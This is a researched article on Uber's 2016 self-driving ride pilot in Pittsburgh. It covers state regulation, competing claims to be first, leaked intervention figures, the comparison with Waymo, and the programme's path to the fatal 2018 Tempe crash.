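# Uber's self-driving ride pilot in Pittsburgh, September 2016

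## What Uber launched in Pittsburgh, and in what sense it was first

On 14 September 2016, the ride-hailing company Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania. The cars were Ford Fusion hybrids with cameras, radar and laser sensors, and a computer controlled the steering, braking and acceleration for much of each trip. Two Uber employees sat in the front seats and took over when the computer could not handle the driving. Only customers Uber invited could ride, and the rides were free. Much of the press coverage used the word "driverless", which was not literally accurate because of the two employees in the front.

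### Why Uber wanted the cars

Uber's app puts people who want a ride in touch with people who drive their own cars for money. By 2016 the company had about 1.5 million of those drivers and a valuation of $68 billion, according to Toh's *Uber Debuts Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh* (2016), and it planned eventually to replace many of the drivers with machines. Travis Kalanick, its co-founder and chief executive, explained why in an interview for Chafkin's *Uber's First Self-Driving Fleet Arrives in Pittsburgh This Month* (2016), which Bloomberg Businessweek published that August. Google had been testing self-driving cars for years and was moving towards a ride service of its own. If Uber had no such car, Kalanick said, it would have no business left; developing one was "basically existential for us". The threat was one of price. A rival with no drivers to pay could undercut Uber on every trip,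 and Kalanick expected fares in self-driving cars to fall, in the long run, below the cost per mile of a private car. (Google was also an investor in Uber at the time, through its parent company's venture fund.)

Carnegie Mellon University had been building robots in Pittsburgh for some thirty years, and near the end of 2014 Kalanick flew in to recruit engineers. John Bares, who had run the university's National Robotics Engineering Center for 13 years, turned him down three times and then joined in January 2015. Uber opened its Advanced Technologies Center (ATC, later the Advanced Technologies Group, or ATG) in the city early that year. The center hired away about 40 of Carnegie Mellon's faculty and researchers, which, according to Toh, upset people locally. By September 2016 some 500 people worked there, according to Pittsburgh's mayor, Bill Peduto, in Cecilia Kang's New York Times article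 *No Driver?* (2016).

Uber announced its first road tests on 19 May 2016. According to Uber's *Steel City's New Wheels* (2016), a hybrid Fusion would collect mapping data and test its self-driving functions on the city's streets, with a trained driver in the driver's seat whenever the car was driving itself. Uber employees began commuting in the cars that spring, and passengers from outside the company followed in September.

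### Supervised and driverless cars

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls the speed. A Level 2 system does both, but a person has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the system handles all of the driving under certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 car does not need a person to take over as long as it stays within a defined area or set of conditions, and a Level 5 car has no such limits.

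The scale is easy to confuse with the simpler distinction between supervised and driverless cars. A supervised car has someone aboard who is responsible for the driving, even if that person rarely touches the wheel, while a driverless car has no one aboard in that role.

In September 2016, sources disagreed about the Fusions' level of automation. ABC News put them at Level 3, according to Wood's *Uber Unveils Fleet of Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh* (2016). *Auto-Uber in the Steel City* (2016), a blog post from the North Carolina Journal of Law & Technology, used "High Automation", SAE's name for Level 4. They disagreed partly because SAE's levels describe what a system is designed to do, so a prototype intended to reach Level 4 can carry that label while a person still supervises every mile. The cars were closer to Level 2 when judged by the work the people in the front seats had to do.

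Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving work, later also said in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that the company's cars could not drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". Uber had been running them the same way in Pittsburgh for months. Levandowski had a reason to understate what the cars could do, because he was arguing that California should not make Uber apply for a testing permit, but his description matches what passengers and reporters saw in Pittsburgh.

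### The service on its first day

Invited customers requested a car in the ordinary Uber app. If a self-driving Fusion was available, Uber might send it; otherwise, they got a normal car with a human driver at the normal fare. About 1,000 customers were invited, according to Robotics 24/7's *Self-Driving Uber Cars Hit the Road in Pittsburgh*. Uber waived its standard local rate of $1.30 a mile for self-driving trips, but its email to the invited customers said the rides were free "for now", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Won't Need Permit From PUC For Self-Driving Cars Until It Starts*.

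The safety driver, a trained employee, sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and took control when needed. The second employee sat alongside with a laptop, monitored the car's three-dimensional picture of the street and took notes for the software engineers. A tablet in the back seat showed passengers what the car was doing. Uber, which meant to do without safety drivers one day, hoped the tablet would keep passengers from chatting to them. One of the first customers, a 27-year-old bartender named Taylor Pollier, took a 15-minute ride to work. He told the Associated Press that it felt like any other Uber (*Uber riders in Pittsburgh get a taste of driverless future*, 2016).

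The cars served Downtown and the Strip District, the old industrial quarter where the ATC had its offices, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pennsylvania PUC Wants Statewide Discussion on Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2016). The operating area was about 31 square kilometres, or 12 square miles. The Agence France-Presse story *Uber launches groundbreaking driverless car service* (2016) gave the mistaken impression that the cars covered the whole city. The local paper's account also fits the technology better. The cars found their way by comparing sensor readings with a prior map, a detailed three-dimensional map of the streets that Uber had made in advance, so unmapped streets were of little use to them.

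Uber owned roughly two dozen self-driving cars and put four into service on the first day, though reports from that week give numbers from four to "dozens". Toh and Agence France-Presse both report that four were available to passengers at the start, and the Agence France-Presse reporter also saw at least a dozen more that looked ready to go. *Uber Launches Test of Autonomous Cars in Pittsburgh*, on Cars.com, says that Uber's engineers had bought and modified about two dozen Fusions and were using some of them. The Associated Press took its photographs at a press preview on 12 September, two days before the launch, and the captions said that dozens of Fusions would pick up riders. They seem to have confused the size of the fleet with the number of cars in service.

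The figure of 100 cars that also circulated referred to Volvos, not Fusions. In August, Chafkin reported that the Pittsburgh fleet would consist of Volvo XC90 sport-utility vehicles, and that Volvo had delivered a handful and was due to supply 100 by the end of the year. Peduto still mentioned 100 Volvos in the days before the launch. If this was a mistake, it began with Uber, whose first press statement had implied that Volvo would supply the cars, as Traffic Technology Today pointed out once the Fusions appeared. The Associated Press had named Fusions as early as August, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber set to make semi-autonomous rides a reality in Pittsburgh* gave both versions. On launch day, Uber was still fitting out the Volvos.

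### What Pennsylvania required

Pennsylvania had no law on self-driving cars in 2016. Kurt Myers, a deputy secretary at the state's Department of Transportation (PennDOT), gave the state's official position to legislators in March 2017 in his *SB 427 Testimony*. He said existing law did not specifically address the testing of highly automated vehicles (Levels 3 to 5) and did not rule out such tests when a driver was in the driver's seat.

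The need for a licence came from ordinary traffic law. vLex's *75 Pa.C.S. § 1501 Drivers Required to Be Licensed* (2023) bars anyone without a valid licence from driving a motor vehicle on a Pennsylvania highway, unless the law expressly exempts them. The state's Vehicle Code, in Justia's *2023 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2023), defines a driver as someone who "drives or is in actual physical control of a vehicle". Neither passage mentions the driver's seat or hands on the wheel. Reporters in 2016 repeated the rule that a licensed driver had to be in the driver's seat, but this was therefore PennDOT's interpretation of a general code, as its officials said. "The law is silent," Roger Cohen, the department's policy director, says in Route Fifty's *Anybody Can Test a Driverless Car in Pennsylvania* (2016), first published in The Atlantic. Uber needed no special permit,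 registration or safety clearance for the cars. California would not have allowed the same free rides, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Hodgepodge of Self-Driving Vehicle Laws Raises Safety Concerns*.

Paid rides fell under a different agency, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, which regulates taxis and ride-hailing in most of the state. On 15 September, the day after the launch, the commission issued a statement, reproduced in PA Capitol Digest's *PUC Encourages Thorough Study, Public Discussion Of Self-Driving Vehicle Services* (2016). It said that any business carrying the public for payment had to obtain the commission's authority first and show that it could operate safely. No one had applied to do this with self-driving vehicles, and the commission had not authorised any "fully-autonomous vehicles" for services under its jurisdiction. That phrase did not describe the Fusions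 well, but the approval requirement applied to any paid service, whether a person or a computer drove. The commission had no jurisdiction over Uber's free trips and would gain it only when the company began to charge, according to Associated Press' *Agency says driverless cars will need OK once Uber charges* (2016).

Uber made the rides free partly because charging for them would have required approval from the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, according to PropertyCasualty360's *What happens if a self-driving Uber is in a crash* (2016). It also had recent reason to be careful: two weeks before the launch, the commission had upheld an $11.4 million fine against it for running its ordinary paid service without permission. Relations then improved, and in January 2017 the commission gave Uber's affiliate the state's first permanent ride-hailing licence. The licence required any autonomous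 vehicles to comply with PennDOT's safety rules, according to the commission's *PUC Approves Uber /Rasier-PA Application for Permanent Operating Authority* (2017).

Uber insured the self-driving cars for up to $5 million per incident, against $1 million for its ordinary cars. The higher figure matched the one in a bill that the state senate had not yet voted on. The Washington Post's *For some safety experts, Uber's self-driving taxi test isn't something to hail* reports that Uber had no duty to give regulators any data from the cars. In the same article, Joan Claybrook, a former head of the federal road-safety agency, complained that the company was using commuters as guinea pigs when it could run exactly the same tests without members of the public in the back seat.

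The city had done little to prepare. Its fire and emergency services did not know where the cars would go, according to *No Driver?*, and the assistant police chief had signed a nondisclosure agreement before taking a ride. Peduto defended the approach, saying that a city could put up red tape or roll out the red carpet, and that the human monitor in each car would keep people safe. In June, PennDOT had set up a task force that included Uber and General Motors to write a testing policy, but its recommendations did not come out until November.

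### The claim to be first

nuTonomy, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had begun picking up passengers in Singapore on 25 August, about three weeks before Uber's launch, so Uber was not first in the world. nuTonomy had six cars, modified Renault Zoes and Mitsubishi i-MiEVs, which kept to one district, carried backup drivers and took riders by invitation. On the day before the Pittsburgh launch, nuTonomy said its cars had not had an accident. The two trials were of the same kind, though Uber's streets were harder, with steep hills and hundreds of bridges, and its customers came through an app they already used.

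Some of the claims to a world first were true when people made them, including Chafkin's statement on 18 August that no car or technology company had yet reached this milestone. *No Driver?*, in the New York Times, was already out of date when it appeared in print on 11 September, because it still described Pittsburgh as the first city in the world where passengers could hail an autonomous vehicle. Uber itself announced the world's first "Self-Driving Ubers", a claim that covered only its own service.

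Low-speed automated shuttles had carried passengers on restricted routes before nuTonomy did, including in the European project CityMobil2. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Uber Announces Self-Driving Passenger Pilot, Raises New Regulatory Questions* mentions these shuttles and therefore credits Uber only with the first passenger pilot to use highway vehicles. The piece was a response to Uber's August announcement, but nuTonomy had cars on the road before Uber did.

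The claim to be first holds within the United States if it is worded carefully. Google, Delphi and others had tested self-driving cars on public roads, but none had offered the public a ride service. The Associated Press called Uber the first company to make self-driving cars available to "the general public" in the country, which is a generous description of a service with about 1,000 invited customers. Toh wrote more carefully that self-driving cars had never been "so freely available" to Americans. It would be accurate to say that Uber ran the first service in the United States to offer selected members of the public rides in supervised self-driving cars on ordinary city streets.

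Uber's pilot could be called the first robotaxi service only if "robotaxi" covers any hired car that drives itself some of the time. In the strict sense, a robotaxi needs no safety driver within its service area. Uber's cars had safety drivers, Kalanick and Levandowski wrote in the launch statement, "because they require human intervention in many conditions, including bad weather". Even with those problems solved, they expected a mix of human drivers and self-driving cars, partly because of the limits of the software. In BuzzFeed's *Backseat driving with the head of Uber's autonomous car team*, Levandowski said there was "a long way to go" before the driver could leave the car.

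Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies self-driving technology, had taken a similar view of the August announcement. In KQED's *Uber to Roll Out Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh*, he compared the plan to a tightrope walk with a net. He told the Pittsburgh radio station WESA that Uber would be continuing its research with passengers on board, and that the pilot was partly marketing. Uber officials told Agence France-Presse that they wanted to reduce the number of employees in each car to one and then to none, but would give no dates. Kalanick had acknowledged in August that nobody yet had software that could "reliably drive a car safely without a human".

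## What the cars could do, and how often people took over

In September 2016, Uber's Fusions could follow a street in traffic, stop for red lights and pedestrians, and make many turns without help, but on the press rides before the launch a safety driver took over every few miles. Six months later, Uber's whole test fleet averaged less than one mile between takeovers. The evidence comes from people who rode in the cars and from company documents that reporters obtained in 2017 and 2018.

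### How the cars drove themselves

The most important sensor was the lidar, which times reflected laser pulses to measure distance and build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. A large unit spun on the roof, and smaller ones sat at the corners of the car. The sensors had a range of more than 100 metres in all directions, according to Aupperlee's *Pittsburgh offers ultimate test for Uber's self-driving Fusions* (2016). HPPR's *What It's Like To Ride In A (Nearly) Self-Driving Uber* (2016) attributes 1.4 million distance measurements a second to stationary and spinning cameras, but they almost certainly came from the lidar.

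Lidar does not pick up colour, so cameras detected traffic lights, brake lights and signs. Radar covered the full circle around the car, GPS gave an approximate position, and three inertial measurement units tracked the car's movement. Rash (2016), in *Uber Starts Testing Four Self-Driving Cars on Pittsburgh Streets*, and Marketplace's *Uber revs up first fleet of ‘driver-less’ cars in Pittsburgh* (2016) both list 20 cameras and seven lasers. The Associated Press, in *Uber riders in Pittsburgh get a taste of driverless future*, lists seven cameras and 20 spinning lasers, and seems to have swapped the two numbers. Aupperlee's figure of 22 cameras comes from a ride in May, so the equipment may have changed by the launch.

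Uber had spent about a year and a half making the prior map, which included lane markings, buildings, potholes, fire hydrants, traffic lights, trees and parked cars, according to Chafkin. As the car moved, a liquid-cooled computer in the boot searched for the position where the sensor readings matched the map, a step called localisation. Uber wanted that position to be accurate to the inch. GPS alone could not keep a car in its lane because it was accurate only to about 10 feet, roughly the width of a lane.

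Once the computer had the car's position, it could separate the street from the things moving on it. Anything in the sensor readings but not on the map was likely to be a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vehicle. The computer then set the steering, throttle and brakes. It kept a safe distance from the vehicle in front and otherwise drove at the speed limit, according to Ingraham's *I Drove Around Pittsburgh in a Self-Driving Uber*.

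Engineers had also added instructions for local conditions. On one road where oncoming trucks tended to drift out of their lane, the car kept close to the kerb. It also paused at a green light if the first car opposite was signalling left, because Pittsburgh drivers customarily let that car go first (the "Pittsburgh left").

The computer returned control to the safety driver when another car swerved into the lane, or when it could not identify something or find a way around it. The safety driver could also take over at any time by turning the wheel, touching a pedal or hitting a red button. A chime marked the switch to human control, and a silver button returned control to the computer. Both kinds of switch to human control are called interventions or disengagements, but only those initiated by the computer necessarily mean that the software had reached its limit.

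### Why bridges were hard

During Chafkin's ride in August 2016, the chime sounded while the car was crossing the Allegheny River. The safety driver took the wheel, and a few seconds later a second chime signaled that the computer was driving again. "Bridges are really hard," said Raffi Krikorian, who ran the ATC.

Bridges made it hard for the system to locate the car precisely. On an ordinary street, the computer could match buildings, trees and poles to its map, but a bridge has open air on both sides and one stretch looks much like the next. With too few landmarks, the system had to fall back on less precise information, and GPS could be out by a whole lane.

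Most of the reported bridge crossings went well. A car carrying reporters from Quartz crossed two bridges without trouble. MIT Technology Review's *What to Know Before You Get In a Self-driving Car* (2016) describes the exception. Its reporter was in the driver's seat, in slow traffic on a bridge, when the steering wheel began to turn left. The car edged towards oncoming traffic, the engineer shouted "Grab the wheel," and the reporter did. The reporter guessed that the cause was a software bug or sensors confused by the open space. The second guess fits what Krikorian had said about bridges, but the article does not report any finding from Uber.

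### What reporters and customers saw

Uber gave dozens of journalists rides in the days before the launch. *Uber debuts self-driving vehicles in landmark Pittsburgh trial* (Somerville, 2016) describes a Reuters ride of about an hour. With nobody touching the controls, the car stopped at red lights, crossed a bridge, went around a mail truck and slowed down for someone opening a car door. The crew still intervened every few miles. Company protocol had the safety driver take over to let pedestrians cross, to get through a construction zone and to turn left across traffic, so some of these interventions don't show whether the software could have handled the situation.

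Quartz's reporters counted two takeovers in five miles, both because of stopped trucks. Agence France-Presse's *Testing the driverless Uber* (2016) puts the average at one every couple of miles. Stopped and double-parked trucks come up in nearly every account. The lidar could measure exactly where a truck was, but the software could not predict that it would stay there. Ingraham's car sat behind one until the safety driver steered around it. At a four-way stop, the car also waited for other drivers to come to a complete stop while one after another rolled through.

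The cars often reacted well to sudden events. Agence France-Presse's car was turning left at a four-way stop when another driver cut across it. The person in the driver's seat grabbed for the wheel and the red button, but the car had already braked. MIT Technology Review's car stopped gently, well short of two pedestrians who had run into the road. Several reporters found the driving smooth but timid. The car HPPR describes would not turn right on a red light, though that is usually legal in Pennsylvania, and its turns felt "painfully slow".

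Some interventions were plainly not failures. In *It's not easy turning over the wheel to an automated system*, Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reporter Ed Blazina kept touching the brake out of habit when cars ahead slowed down. He also swerved around a car door that opened in front of him. The technician told him he had done the right thing but was convinced the car would have coped, which the ride itself cannot confirm. A cautious safety driver prevents some crashes but also interrupts many manoeuvres that would have gone fine, and a simple count of interventions does not distinguish between the two.

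In *Behind the wheel of Uber's new self-driving car, which hits the road*, Hawkins reports that his car kept dropping out of self-driving mode unexpectedly. The engineers could not tell him why without going through its data logs. Other reporters told him that this had not happened to them.

Staying alert was another problem. When Quartz's Mike Murphy took the driver's seat, he soon let go of the wheel and started chatting with the engineer, who had to tell him to pay attention. Agence France-Presse's reporter thought the most dangerous thing about the ride was how easy it was to forget to watch the road. Uber's safety drivers were trained, unlike the reporters, but Ingraham could imagine one losing focus during a long shift.

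These rides are limited evidence of what the cars could do. Uber chose the routes. Blazina's was a pre-programmed loop, and Quartz's reporters found very little traffic on most of theirs. Hawkins called the whole event "tightly scripted". The weather on his ride was clear. Uber's team told Ingraham that tests in rain had gone well, but would not give him a direct answer about snow.

Customers' trips were less carefully arranged. Digital Trends' *Uber’s Pittburgh robotaxis amuse riders, still struggle with double parked cars* includes interviews with two customers about a month after the launch. At the time, the cars ran between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., generally on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Aaron Butler, a lawyer, said the human drove "at least 30 percent of the time". On the first ride taken by Michelle Bastable-Maher, an IT consultant, the human took over once, among crowds of pedestrians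 downtown. She believed the car had driven all but the first 100 yards of her second trip.

### The incidents of late September 2016

Two incidents in the pilot's second week briefly looked like software failures. On the night of 24 September, people passing the corner of Bigelow Boulevard and Herron Avenue saw one of the Fusions pulled over with another car behind it. Two nights later, Nathan Stachelek, an Uber driver, saw a Fusion enter Atwood Street, a one-way street, in the wrong direction and filmed it backing out. Uber told Quartz (2016) that another car had tapped the Fusion's fender in the first incident, and that it had no record of the second. The police had no reports of either.

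Jalopnik's *Are Uber's Self-Driving Cars Driving Like Asshats Around Pittsburgh?* (2016) includes more detail from Uber. According to its spokeswoman, the other driver had hit the stationary Fusion from behind. On 7 October the company confirmed that the car on Atwood Street had not been in self-driving mode. If so, neither incident counts against the software, although a safety driver going the wrong way down a one-way street reflects poorly on the human backup. Outsiders could not check either explanation because Uber held the logs and did not have to share them.

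### The figures that leaked in 2017 and 2018

In March 2017 the technology news site Recode obtained internal documents on the performance of Uber's test cars. In the week ending 8 March, 43 cars drove 20,354 miles under computer control, averaging 0.8 miles per intervention and roughly 200 miles per critical intervention, Uber's term for one that prevented a likely collision. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* (2017) puts the second figure at 196 miles and defines a critical situation as one in which the car would otherwise have caused harm or more than $5,000 of property damage.

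These figures cover cars in Pennsylvania, Arizona and California, not just the Pittsburgh pilot. By then the fleet had grown well beyond the four Fusions of launch day and included Volvos. According to IBTimes UK, the count left out accidental disengagements and those at the end of a route, but Uber told Anand (2017), in *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, that its disengagements could include handovers near the end of a trip. If the 0.8 figure did include them, it understates how far the cars could go mid-route.

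Anand had obtained a separate report on Arizona for about the same week. On Scottsdale Road, a straight, multi-lane street, the cars averaged 0.67 miles per intervention. On a loop at Arizona State University, they averaged 1.3 miles per intervention and covered 449 miles without a critical intervention. Pittsburgh's difficult streets therefore cannot fully explain the low average.

Progress wasn't steady either. Miles per intervention went from 0.9 in January to 1 in February, then to 0.71 and 0.8. Miles per critical intervention fell from 125 to 50 within a week in February, then rose to 160, fell to 115 and rose to 196. The February drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Even at 5,000 miles a week, the fleet's total at the start of the year, critical interventions would have risen from about 40 to about 100. Changes in the software, the routes or the way people classified events seem more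 likely causes.

An average of 0.8 miles between interventions works out to about 25,400 interventions over the 20,354 miles driven that week. About 104 of those, or one in every 245, were critical. A five-mile trip would have averaged about six interventions, and around one such trip in 40 would have included a critical one.

If interventions were independent and equally likely on every mile, the chance of a trip without any would be e^(−trip length ÷ miles per intervention). For a five-mile trip at 0.8 miles per intervention, that is about one in 500.

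But interventions were not independent. They clustered around double-parked trucks, construction zones and crowded crossings, and some safety drivers were presumably quicker to take over than others. Clustering leaves more trips without an intervention than the formula predicts. Suppose a fifth of the miles were on easy streets, with one intervention every 10 miles, and the rest were on streets with one every 0.65 miles. The overall average would still be one every 0.8 miles, but if each trip kept to one kind of street, about 12% of five-mile trips would have no intervention. A smooth ride like Bastable-Maher's second one can therefore happen even when the average is poor, so it is weak evidence about the average.

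Walker Smith, the law professor, told Anand that the safety drivers seemed to be intervening regularly out of caution, and that one week was too short to judge progress. He also said the cars would have to perform far better and more consistently before the drivers could be removed. Uber also counted "bad experiences", such as hard braking or jerking that might startle a passenger, and recorded one every two miles on Scottsdale Road.

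Soon after the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, The New York Times reported on about 100 pages of Uber documents it had obtained. By then Uber had more than 150 self-driving cars in the Phoenix area. As of March 2018, Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention, according to Dailymotion's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*. The cars also had trouble in construction zones and next to taller vehicles, according to 12News.

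The cars probably averaged fewer than 13 miles per intervention, since that figure was a goal. It applied only to Arizona, where the closest earlier figures are 0.67 and 1.3 miles on the two routes. At 13 miles per intervention, the formula gives a five-mile trip about a 68% chance of needing no intervention. That would have been a large improvement on 2017, but roughly one trip in three would still have needed a person to take over.

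### Was Waymo 5,000 times better?

Google's self-driving project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. It had reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles on California roads over the previous year, or one every 5,128 miles. The IBTimes UK article *Alphabet's Waymo '5,000 times better' than Uber at autonomous driving, statistics show* compares this with about one every mile for Uber, and presents both numbers as data from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). But Uber's 20,354 miles came from the leak, and the company had not yet filed a report in California.

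The larger error was to compare Uber's count, which included nearly every takeover, with Waymo's, which left out most of them. As *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* (Harris, 2017) explains, Waymo simulated what the car would have done if the safety driver hadn't taken over, and reported the event only if the car would have done something unsafe. The company acknowledged that its cars left self-driving mode "many thousands" of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. If that meant 10,000 times, for illustration, Waymo's rate on a count more like Uber's would have been one every 64 miles. Its cars would still have gone 80 times as far between takeovers as Uber's.

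Uber's critical interventions are more comparable to Waymo's reported disengagements. Waymo averaged 5,128 miles per reported disengagement, about 26 times Uber's 196 miles per critical intervention. Waymo also calculated that in nine of its disengagements, the car would have hit something if the driver had done nothing. That is one about every 70,700 miles, or about 360 times Uber's figure. Uber's category falls between the two Waymo counts. The "unsafe" standard for Waymo's reported disengagements covers more than likely collisions, while Uber's threshold of harm or $5,000 of damage did not require a simulation to show that the car would have hit anything.

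Waymo was far ahead on all of these comparisons, and differences in counting alone can't plausibly explain so wide a gap. But the figures don't show how much safer Waymo's cars were, because each company classified its own events, they drove on different roads, and Uber's figure covers one week while Waymo's covers a year. Morris (2017), in *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress*, points out that Uber drove many of its miles in urban Pittsburgh, arguably a harder place to drive than a California highway. None of the figures measures how often either company's cars would have crashed without a safety driver, or how they would have compared with ordinary human drivers.

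Publishing such rates can also distort them. A former Uber manager argued in The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) that companies that report honestly look further behind, and that the measure gives safety drivers a reason not to take over when they should. Waymo, which averaged 11,017 miles per disengagement in 2018, also said that disengagements alone were not enough to judge a self-driving car.

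In April 2026, California adopted rules that replaced companies' disengagement reports with reports of system failures, hard braking and stranded vehicles. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) was still warning that February that disengagement reports were "not designed for comparative analysis". California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also records that commenters on the draft rules had pushed for a narrower measure that would leave out routine takeovers.

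## How the programme grew, stopped and was sold, 2016 to 2020

On 14 December 2016, three months after the Pittsburgh launch, Uber started carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvo XC90s. California's DMV sent Uber a letter the same day ordering it to stop until it had a testing permit, according to Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Twenty other companies already had one. Uber replied that it did not need a permit because its cars could not drive themselves continuously, although it promoted them as "self-driving", as Canadian Underwriter's *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* points out.

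After a week of talks failed, the DMV moved on 21 December to revoke the registrations of 16 Uber cars, according to Thanawala's Associated Press story (2016), saying it should not have issued them because the cars were not properly marked as test vehicles. Uber took the cars off the road. KQED reported that it was not clear whether the company or the DMV had acted first.

### The red lights in San Francisco

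A video from that week showed one of the Volvos running a red light. Uber blamed and suspended the safety driver, and said the incident showed why it believed in self-driving cars. In February 2017 The New York Times, drawing on internal documents and two anonymous employees, traced the problem to the cars' mapping software. According to *Uber's Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights* (Morris, 2017), the software had missed at least six red lights. The cars also could not handle bike lanes safely.

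The two explanations are partly compatible. If the software missed a light, the safety driver should still have braked, so both failed. But Uber mentioned only the human failure, which is a reason for caution about its similar explanation of the Atwood Street incident in Pittsburgh.

### Arizona, the Waymo lawsuit and the growth of the fleet

Uber trucked the San Francisco cars to Tempe, Arizona, next to Phoenix, where they soon began carrying passengers. Arizona had few requirements for companies testing such cars. Companies did not have to apply first, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents. They only needed someone, inside or outside the car, who could direct its movement if necessary.

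In Pittsburgh, Volvos joined the Fusions late in 2016. Each Volvo had eight radars, eleven cameras and a single lidar unit on the roof, whereas each Fusion had seven lidar units. By March 2018 all 40 test cars in Tempe were Volvos.

Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, alleging theft of trade secrets. It said Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before leaving Google, and that Uber had gained from them when it bought his self-driving truck company, Otto, in 2016. Uber denied using Waymo's technology, but fired Levandowski that May for not cooperating with its investigation. The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, and Waymo received Uber shares worth about $245 million. The road tests continued, but the programme lost its leader because of the case, which also made Uber's internal fleet projections public.

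By September 2017, a year after the launch, Uber had more than 200 self-driving cars, which had driven over a million miles and given more than 30,000 rides, according to Government Technology's *Uber's Self-Driving Fleet Breaks Million-Mile Mark in First Year* (2017). The company had opened the pilot to all its users and added neighbourhoods. It had also obtained permits in California and returned to San Francisco. Uber's cars had been in one major crash, in Tempe in March. The car was driving itself but was not at fault. No one was hurt, and the company kept its cars off the road for about 48 hours.

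The cars drove a million miles and gave 30,000 rides, which is about 33 miles per ride. An ordinary city trip is much shorter, so the cars must have done most of their driving without customers. If the average ride was five miles, customers were aboard for about 15% of the distance.

By the turn of the year, Uber's self-driving cars had covered about two million miles and provided 50,000 rides. They drove the second million miles in less than four months, at roughly three times the weekly mileage in the documents that leaked in March. These totals combine all the programme's cities, and Uber released no separate figures for Pittsburgh, so it is impossible to say how many rides the original pilot provided.

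It is almost as hard to establish whether those riders paid. The New York Times reported in May 2017 that Uber had begun charging for rides in Pittsburgh that it had first presented as free. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* says that safety drivers had to pick up "paying Uber customers", but the board's final report refers to "free rides" during earlier testing. Neither NTSB document gives a fare or says which city it means. Most likely, the rides were free at first and Uber later charged for at least some of them.

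Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017 to concentrate on development and testing, according to the NTSB. The public rides ended four months before the fatal crash in Tempe.

### From two employees to one

In September and October 2017 Uber added the second employee's note-taking to the safety driver's duties. The driver now reported unusual events by tapping a tablet on the dashboard. Uber told the NTSB that the tablet made the task simple enough for one person and that the change let it put more cars on the road.

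An Uber spokesman later said that the second person had been there for data, not safety. But some employees had warned managers that people would find it harder to stay alert alone. Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, used two people in each car, according to Fortune (2019).

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, emailed Uber executives and lawyers about the programme's safety. He wrote that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). The usual cause, he wrote, was "poor behavior of the operator or the AV (autonomous vehicle) technology", according to Fortune (2018). Some safety drivers did not seem properly trained or vetted, and Miller wanted a second person back in every car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager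 warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). Miller left Uber that month, and the technology news site The Information published the email in December.

Uber's own records list only 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, according to the NTSB, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber. Miller's claim of damage every other day would mean about 14 cases in February 2018 alone. Miller may have included minor knocks and damage to cars that people were driving manually, which would explain much of the difference; if not, Uber's records were incomplete.

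### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Five days after Miller's email, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's Volvos hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe. It was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. The Volvo was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been in self-driving mode for about 19 minutes. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The road was dry and had street lighting, but Herzberg was not at a crosswalk.

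The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The software then kept changing its classification of her, as the data that the NTSB recovered show:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
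| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's way |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it had no record of her steady movement across the road. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane and that unknown objects would stay still. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only after tracking them as a pedestrian for some time. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

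The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the system did not alert the driver when the delay began.

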